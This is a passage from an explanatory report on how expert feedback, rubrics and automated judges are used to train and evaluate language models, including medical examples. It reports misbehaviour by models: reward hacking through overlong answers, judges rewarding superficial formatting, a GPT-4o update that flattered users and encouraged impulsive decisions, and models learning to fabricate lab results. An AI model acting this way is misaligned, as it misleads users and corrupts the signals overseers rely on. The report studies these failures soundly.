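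Experts then helped resolve the disputed cases in one of three ways. They edited a model's draft changes to the guide, answered a model's questions about the rules, or labelled disputed remarks and gave their reasons. In the last two methods, a model used the experts' responses to revise the guide. The researchers tested each version by having models apply it to remarks the experts had already labelled.

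| Guide the models used | Match with experts' labels |
|---|---|
| Experts' guide after six months | 57.8% |
| First guide, revised from experts' answers to questions (best version) | 60.5% |
| First guide, revised from experts' labels and reasons | 64.9% |

Labelling real cases worked better than answering abstract questions about rules. This fits Lin and colleagues' finding that experts' written criteria mostly made a model worse at reproducing the experts' scores. People may be better at judging a case and explaining their judgement than at stating a general rule. Forum AI's interviewers start from real answers for a similar reason.

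The method saved less time than the comparison suggests, because the experts already knew the task before they gave their few hours of feedback. With the best guide, the models were still wrong on more than a third of remarks. But the experts' contribution seems to have mattered, because two established methods that let a model improve its own instructions without gold labels both produced worse results than the first guide.

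A platform could use the same approach for a medical rubric by having several models apply the draft and sending the lung specialist the answers they graded differently. If half the models accepted "see a doctor" as advice to seek urgent care, she could add a line saying that it isn't enough.

### When the judge's marks become rewards

An automated judge's mistakes do more harm when its marks are used to train a model, and judges with the same F1 score can make different kinds of mistakes. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are good. A lenient judge passes all 60, but also 30 of the 40 bad ones. A strict judge passes 40 of the good answers and none of the bad ones. Both have an F1 score of 0.80 for identifying good answers, but the lenient judge would reward most of the bad answers in training.

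Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, found this problem among eight judges of citations. Each judge decided whether a source was relevant to a claim and whether it supported the claim. For example, a calculus textbook cited for the claim that a Taylor series is a finite sum is relevant, but it doesn't support the claim because it says the sum is infinite. Judges with similar F1 scores differed substantially in how often they accepted bad citations or rejected good ones.

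More expensive models weren't always better judges. GPT-5-mini had the best F1 for relevance, 0.908, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.866 at an estimated 23 times the cost per decision. The differences between judges were within the margin of error when they assessed whether sources supported the claims.

*Judging the Judges* measured how much the choice of judge affects training. The researchers trained copies of one small model with the same medical rubrics and changed only the judge. The models' final scores on HealthBench ranged from 0.296 to 0.339.

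Averaging two judges' scores can reward an answer that one of them scored low. Suppose a model writes four answers to the same question. Three score 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. A lenient judge gives the fourth 1.0 and a strict judge gives it 0.2. The average is 0.6, which is above the group's mean, so training makes the disputed answer more likely.

When the judges' ratings of an answer were far apart, by more than 30% of the scale in the medical experiments, the researchers therefore kept that answer from pushing the model in either direction. They replaced its reward with the mean reward of the other answers, here 0.5.

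| Source of the reward | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, averaged | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, disputed answers dropped | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, averaged | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, disputed answers dropped | 0.364 |

The averages in the last two rows gave more weight to the more certain rating. In both pairs, averaging alone did no better than the best single judge, but also dropping disputed answers did better. GPT-4o mini had served as both a training judge and the grader, but the best combination still came first when a model from another company regraded the answers.

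On science questions, the gain over the best single judge was too small to distinguish from chance (0.412 against 0.406). The medical result depended heavily on the cut-off. In a test on 1,000 questions, the combined reward from Gemini and DeepSeek led to a score of 0.314 with no answers dropped and 0.330 with the 30% cut-off, but only 0.301 at 25% and 0.273 at 35%. A real effect would probably change more smoothly. The published margins of error for HealthBench come from resampling the test questions, so they don't include variation between training runs.

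Dropping a disputed answer also discards the rating from whichever judge was right. One question asked whether doctors may override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother. The rubric required the answer to say that they should not, but the model answered that overriding her could be justified. GPT-4o mini still gave the answer 4.99 out of 5, while a newer DeepSeek model gave it 1.96. In four runs with this pair of judges, GPT-4o mini rated 99.6% of the dropped answers higher than the DeepSeek model did, so most of these disputes were level noise. The developer could have adjusted for GPT-4o mini's leniency or sent a sample of the disputed answers to an expert.

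Li, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *EVOLM*, had less success with panels. They trained one model to write both answers and the rubrics for marking them, while a small, fixed judge applied the rubrics. With this single judge, the model averaged 69.3% on 12 benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge. With a panel of five judges, it averaged between 66.2% and 67.7%, depending on which of five methods the researchers used to combine the judges' marks.

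The researchers suspect that the judges used the scale differently. If one judge scores nearly every answer between 0.8 and 0.9 and another uses the whole range, the second largely decides the average. This experiment is weak evidence against panels in general. Three of the five judges were smaller than the single judge. A still smaller judge, which did badly on a standard test of ranking answers, led to an average of 67.9% when used alone, slightly better than any panel. Differences of a point or two may therefore depend little on the quality of the judging.

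### Why agreement between judges is not enough

Both experiments used disagreement among the judges as a warning, but judges can also agree on a mistake. If six models had all learned that surgery treats emphysema, they would all pass the answer about air under the skin. Their disagreement score would be zero, so He's method would not send the answer to an expert, and the filter in *Judging the Judges* would let it influence training.

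Li and colleagues used pairs of answers from HealthBench to test whether their model's rubrics scored the same answer higher as rubrics written by physicians. The two agreed 58.4% of the time, compared with 52.5% for rubrics written by GPT-4.1 and 50% for guessing. A very small judge applied the models' rubrics and a larger one applied the physicians', which may explain part of the disagreement. Even so, these results give little reason to replace the physicians' rubrics.

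Leung's gold labels came from six models and a human reviewer. The models split on 378 of the 1,248 decisions, and the reviewer settled those. On these decisions, individual models matched the reviewer 38% to 85% of the time on relevance and 43% to 67% on support. The reviewer also confirmed all 870 unanimous decisions. The models may have been right, but the questions covered 25 subjects, from neurology to Bhutanese music, and a reviewer who starts from six matching verdicts may defer to them, as Recchia's freelancers deferred to GPT-4.

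A judge can match experts' verdicts for reasons the experts would reject. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who froze during a presentation. A judge picks a sympathetic reply over a cold one, but only because the sympathetic reply has a bulleted list. The verdict counts as correct on a test, yet training on such verdicts would teach a model to write lists.

The researchers then compared two judges that explain their choices. The judges' accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on three standard tests. Each judge then supplied the reward for training the same model. The rewards rose in both cases, but one trained model improved while the other's performance collapsed. The judge used to train the model that collapsed had given unsound reasons for 59% of its correct verdicts on one of the tests, compared with 40% for the other judge. The researchers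 compared only two judges, so other differences between them could explain the result. Another AI model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote the reference reasons and decided whether the judges' reasons matched them. An expert platform could use its reviewers' own reasons as the reference instead.

A platform that relies on automated judges should therefore have experts check some of the answers the judges agree on. Suppose the judges agree on 9,000 of 10,000 answers and are wrong about 5% of those. Experts could settle all 1,000 disputes and still leave 450 mistakes. An expert who read 200 of the agreed answers, chosen at random, would find about ten mistakes on average. She should record her verdict and reasons before seeing the judges', so that the platform can tell whether she and the judges applied the same criteria.

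## Does expert feedback make models more accurate?

There is good evidence that experts find errors in models' answers, although they also miss many. Physicians improved answers from 2024 models when they reviewed them, but not answers from models released about seven months later. Several experiments found that models scored higher on tests after training on expert feedback, but few of them show that the experts' feedback caused the improvement or that the answers became more accurate.

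### How many errors do experts find?

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, collected correct and flawed solutions in five datasets, with experts' notes on what was wrong. The subjects included medicine, science, law, programming and the invented language Lojban. The researchers also measured how well experts could spot the flaws:

| Material | Who judged it | Flawed items recognised | Right error described |
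|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to hard medical questions | One clinician | 44% | 34% |
| Sentences about law | One expert | 82% | 59% |
| Sentences about surgery | Majority of three clinicians | 90% | 85% |
| Sentences about Lojban grammar | One expert | 87% | 87% |
| Explanations of whether a program works | Programmers | 92% | 60% |
| Computer programs | Programmers | 98% | Not tested |

The medical questions were unusually difficult. The researchers had chosen them so that an older version of GPT-4 got 80% wrong. Clinicians with internet access spent a median of 29 minutes on each. The clinician in the table accepted 92% of the correct answers but also 56% of the flawed ones, for an overall accuracy of 58%. Rejecting every answer would have given an accuracy of 72%, because most of the answers were flawed.

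Deference to the model may explain part of this. The researchers told the clinicians that the model did badly on the last 170 questions. On those questions, the one clinician who reviewed the full set agreed with the model less often (58% of the time, down from 69%) and matched the official answer more often (58%, up from 46%). Results for the other clinicians, who had divided the questions among themselves, hardly changed. Most of them had trained in Britain, while the questions assumed American practice, so some of their "mistakes" may have reflected differences in practice between the two countries.

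The experts' scores for law, surgery and Lojban are probably too high, because the researchers left out sentences on which the original reviewers had disagreed. Even so, the best models of early 2025 matched or beat the experts on most of the tasks. Lojban was the only dataset on which every model did clearly worse than the experts.

Scientific papers provide a harder test because nobody has planted the errors. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, compared the official reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals with reviews by three AI systems, which read the same early versions. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours judging whether each of 2,960 criticisms was correct, whether it mattered, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence.

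| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best-rated human on each paper | 92% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% |
| Lowest-rated human on each paper | 79% | 36% |

The best human reviewers made fewer mistakes than any of the models, but more of their criticisms were minor. The models were limited to five criticisms per paper and the humans were not, which may have raised the models' percentages in the last column by leading them to report only the most important criticisms. The best-rated humans made 544 criticisms that passed all three tests, compared with 259 for GPT-5.2. The last column is also less certain than the one before it, because two scientists judging the same criticism agreed on whether it was correct 86% of the time but on how much it mattered only 60% of the time.

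People and models also noticed different problems. About 26% of the AI criticisms matched nothing in the human reviews, and the scientists considered 82% of those correct. The three AI reviews together raised only 59% of the human criticisms that had passed all three tests. AI reviewers also repeated each other much more than people did. When Kim and colleagues paired criticisms by different reviewers of the same paper, 21% of the pairs from two AI reviewers made the same point, compared with about 3% of the pairs from two people. An editor who already has one AI review will therefore usually learn more from adding a scientist's review than from adding another model's.

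### Can an expert improve a model's answer?

While building HealthBench, OpenAI tested whether physicians could improve on models' answers. It asked physicians to write their best answers to some of the benchmark's conversations, then scored the answers with the benchmark's rubrics. Physicians who worked without a model's help scored lower than the models. Physicians who could see and rewrite answers from August and September 2024 models improved on them. When OpenAI repeated the exercise with April 2025 models, the physicians' versions scored no better than the models' answers.

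This may be partly because doctors' priorities differ from the criteria in rubrics. In *Editing with AI* (2025), doctors prepared replies to patients from a model's drafts. They changed 23.6% of the drafts when they edited the text themselves, and 35.4% when they could tell the model what to change. They corrected misleading or overly general statements and made vague advice definite. All of them shortened answers, because they thought long ones would confuse patients. A rubric that awards points for each fact mentioned can give these shorter answers a lower score.

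An average score can also hide valuable corrections. Suppose a physician edits 100 answers. In five she removes a dangerous error, which raises each score by 40 points. In the other 95 she cuts material that the rubric rewards, which costs 3 points each:

change in average = (5 × 40 − 95 × 3) / 100 = −0.85

The average score falls slightly, even though five patients are much safer. OpenAI's result is therefore good evidence that physicians no longer raised the newer models' overall rubric scores, but weaker evidence that they had stopped catching serious mistakes. To test for that, a platform should count dangerous errors before and after review, separately from the total score.

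### When a good correction is bad training material

A correction can improve one answer and still teach the model something harmful. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) examined 30,000 medical consultations in which a model drafted a clinical note and a clinician edited it. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one addition that was not supported by the material the model had received. For example, a doctor might add a laboratory result that had just arrived. This improves the note, but a model trained to produce that note from the original material learns to make up laboratory results.

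The real edits were private, so the researchers created a substitute from public hospital records. Three small models drafted summaries of patients' hospital stays. GPT-5.5 then edited each draft to match the clinician's summary for that patient, and the researchers trained the small models on the edited versions. The table shows how closely the medical terms in the models' summaries matched those in the clinicians' summaries (from 0 to 1), and how accurate the models' summaries were when checked against the patient's earlier notes (from 1 to 5).

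| Model | Match with clinicians' terms, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) | 0.229 → 0.359 | 2.32 → 2.14 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) | 0.253 → 0.380 | 3.39 → 1.94 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 0.290 → 0.363 | 2.92 → 1.95 |

Training on raw edits made all three models write more like clinicians but less accurately. The researchers then had GPT-5.5 find the unsupported additions in the edits and undo them before training. This kept much of the improvement and largely prevented the loss of accuracy. Nurse practitioners checked summaries for ten hospital stays. In eight, they found the summary from the model trained on raw edits less well supported than the untrained model's. When the model was trained on filtered edits, its summary was at least as well supported as the untrained model's in nine of the ten.

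Ten cases are very few, and simulated edits may differ from real ones. But the cause is easy to understand, and it would affect any platform whose reviewers have information the model wasn't given. If the lung specialist has seen the patient's X-ray, the platform should either add the finding to the question before training on her correction or leave the correction out.

### Training on experts' criteria

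Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested whether rubrics make a better training signal than a single overall mark. In the simplest version of their method, an automated judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is:

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0 and important ones 0.7. Suppose the emphysema rubric has two essential criteria, naming the collapsed lung and mentioning the drain, and one important criterion, sending the patient to a doctor. An answer that only sends the patient to a doctor earns 0.7 of a possible 2.7, or 0.26. One that also mentions the drain earns 1.7 of 2.7, or 0.63. Another version, which gave the judge the whole list of criteria and asked for a single score from 1 to 10, worked somewhat better.

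In one experiment, the researchers trained copies of the same 7-billion-parameter model on about 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested them on 1,000 others. Only the source of the training signal changed:

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of experts' answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's overall mark | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall mark after comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
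| Rubrics written by a model without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubrics written by a model that had seen the reference answers | 35.9% |

The judge's score was almost 11 points higher with physicians' rubrics than with no aid. A model that wrote rubrics without expert material achieved about three-quarters of that gain, so most of it did not depend on physicians. Reference answers added about 4 more points. Physicians' rubrics did no better than those a model wrote from reference answers, so experts may contribute as much by answering the question well as by listing criteria.

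Even the benefit of reference answers is uncertain. In a separate comparison, GPT-4o wrote rubrics without reference answers, and the model trained with those rubrics scored 34.2%, less than one percentage point below the model trained with physicians' rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues work at Scale AI, which sells expert feedback, so they had no commercial reason to make experts' rubrics look replaceable.

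Their larger experiments used about 20,000 questions each in medicine and science. Using rubrics instead of an overall mark raised HealthBench scores by up to 31% and accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, by up to 7%. These gains are relative, so a 7% gain would raise a score of 50% to 53.5%. The science result is better evidence of accuracy because each question has a fixed answer. But models wrote the rubrics in these experiments too, using reference answers in place of expert guidance, so the results are stronger evidence for using rubrics than for using experts.

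The choice of judge also affects the gain. In *Judging the Judges*, the model scored 0.257 on HealthBench before training, and training raised that score by 0.039 with the worst of five judges and by 0.082 with the best. A developer who pays physicians for excellent rubrics could therefore lose about half the benefit by choosing a poor judge.

### Expert, lay and automatic feedback at the same cost

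A fair test of expert feedback would compare models trained on feedback from experts, laypeople and automatic checks, with the same amount of money spent on each. None of the experiments described here did this, but a few came close.

*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* compared rewards under the same training budget. The task was to rewrite a question so that a search system would find documents containing the answer. The researchers turned experts' explanations of about 100 grades into a rubric. The final reward combined the rubric with an automatic check of the search results.

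This combined reward helped because of how the training method works. The model makes eight attempts at each question, and the method compares their scores. If all eight get the same score, the model learns nothing from that question. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of passing a pass/fail test. The chance that all eight fail is:

0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

A scale finer than pass/fail can distinguish a near miss from a complete failure. In the experiment, 6.5% of the groups of eight contained different scores under a pass/fail reward, compared with 44% under the combined reward. The combined reward improved two measures of search quality by up to 6% and 6.7%.

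However, the new reward required extra time from experts. It also differed from the old one in both including expert judgement and being more finely graded, so the comparison doesn't isolate what the experts added. A comparison with a graded automatic reward that didn't use the experts' rubric would measure that better. The experiment also tested whether the system found the right documents, not whether a model then answered correctly.

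Automatic checks and expert criteria may work best together. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes an experiment that used automatic checks for questions with fixed answers and rubrics for open-ended ones. Combining the two kinds of reward worked better than using either alone. A platform could then reserve its experts for questions that a program can't mark.

The evidence suggests that for lay feedback, careful work matters more than quantity. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that adding 12 million unchecked comparisons to a reward model's training data produced almost no improvement. A reward model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 290,000 comparisons selected with human guidance, beat the best earlier open one, which had 70 billion. Fewer than 20 trained annotators did the human work, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 per comparison. They weren't subject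 specialists, so careful annotation can help even without professional expertise. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) argues that existing reward models often outperform non-expert raters, and that only the best annotations can still improve them.

An equal-cost test of expert and lay feedback would need to measure how often laypeople are right on each type of question. Suppose a physician's verdict costs $20 and is right 90% of the time, while a layperson's costs 60 cents, so that $20 buys 33 lay verdicts. If each layperson is right 60% of the time and they judge independently, their majority is right about 88% of the time. If a common misconception lowers each layperson's accuracy to 45%, the majority is right only about 28% of the time. Lay feedback could therefore be good value for questions where most people have some idea of the answer, but very poor value for questions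 about treating air trapped under the skin.

### Testing with the rubrics used in training

Higher scores are less convincing when the test resembles the training signal. Gunjal and colleagues trained and tested on different HealthBench questions, but when they trained on physicians' rubrics, those rubrics came from the same project as the test rubrics. GPT-4o mini was also the judge in both training and testing. A model can do well on such a test by learning what these physicians usually ask for and what this judge usually accepts, without learning any more medicine.

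A model can gain marks by writing longer answers. In *Judging the Judges*, 4% of the untrained model's answers to a 1,000-question test reached the limit of about 4,000 characters, compared with 97% after training with gpt-oss-120b as the judge. The trained model's score fell to 0.208, below the untrained model's 0.266, perhaps partly because the limit cut its answers short. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, a length penalty reduced the average answer from 3,869 characters to 1,815 and the score rose from 0.296 to 0.314, so the extra text had apparently added little of value.

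The clinical summaries are a clearer warning because all three models would have appeared to improve if Jeong and colleagues had measured only how well the summaries matched the clinicians' own. They found the loss of accuracy because they also checked the summaries against the patients' notes. A platform could likewise test a model in a way that its training did not reward. It could have a separate group of experts write the test rubrics, include questions with settled answers, and ask reviewers to compare answers from before and after training without telling them which is which.

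Doximity, which uses physicians' rubrics for both training and testing, has not published a test of this kind. Mullie reports an audit in which physicians rated 50 real interactions without knowing where the answers came from. Their ratings averaged 4.6 out of 5 for citation quality, clinical accuracy, strength of evidence and communication of uncertainty. Mullie calls the result preliminary and acknowledges the small sample.

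The audit didn't compare the tool with an earlier version, so it can't show that PeerCheck's signed reviews or the company's training improved anything. The average score is also a poor measure of how often the tool gives dangerous answers. If each interaction received one score, the average would be 4.6 with either 30 fives and 20 fours or 45 fives and 5 ones. A doctor would be comfortable with the first set of scores but alarmed by the second, in which the tool fails badly in one case out of ten.

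### When user ratings outweigh experts' doubts

The developer also has to act on expert feedback. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it too eager to please. It endorsed users' doubts, encouraged their anger and supported impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days and published an explanation in early May.

According to that explanation, some expert testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the automated test results looked good, and people who tried the new version in a small trial seemed to like it. OpenAI released the model anyway and later called this the wrong decision. It had also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this weakened the main reward, which had been limiting the model's flattery.

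These testers were experienced judges of model behaviour, not physicians or lawyers, and they hadn't specifically identified flattery as the problem. Their warning was vague, while the user ratings were clear and numerical. A company could make such warnings harder to dismiss by asking testers for examples and requiring someone to investigate them before release. A few conversations in which the model praised a bad decision might have persuaded OpenAI to wait. Judgments from an expert feedback platform could also be outweighed if the developer combines them with millions of user ratings, because people may like a confident, flattering answer that a specialist would reject.

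### What is left for experts when models do better

A model that outperforms experts on average can still lack information they have. Many of the clinicians' edits in Jeong's study added facts that the software had never received, so a more capable model would have lacked them too. Experts also know what is normal in their field. Kim's scientists made 260 comments about the AI reviewers' weaknesses, and the largest group, 54, concerned this kind of knowledge. For example, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for publishing too little detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis. The scientist who judged the criticism explained that CERN keeps such material internally and that nobody expects the authors to release it.

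Another 37 comments described cases in which an AI reviewer wrongly reported that something was missing from a paper. Future models may well make this mistake less often, since it comes from losing track of long documents. They may take longer to learn a field's unwritten customs, because less of that knowledge appears in text.

Where a model is usually right, experts' verdicts work better as warnings than as automatic corrections. Suppose a model answers 1,000 medical questions and gets 50 wrong. An expert reviews them with the same success as the clinician in FindTheFlaws, who recognised 44% of the flawed answers and rejected 8% of the correct ones:

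| | Expert objects | Expert accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 50 wrong answers | 22 | 28 |
| 950 right answers | 76 | 874 |

If the platform replaced every answer the clinician objected to with hers, it could fix at most 22 answers and might introduce as many as 76 errors. If it instead sent the 98 disputed answers to a second specialist, with both sets of reasons and sources, it could correct up to 22 of the 50 errors while rechecking less than a tenth of the answers. The clinician's questions were chosen for their difficulty, so an expert would probably do better on ordinary ones. A platform can use hidden test items to estimate how often she catches errors and how often she objects to correct answers, then use those rates to decide which of her objections need a second opinion.
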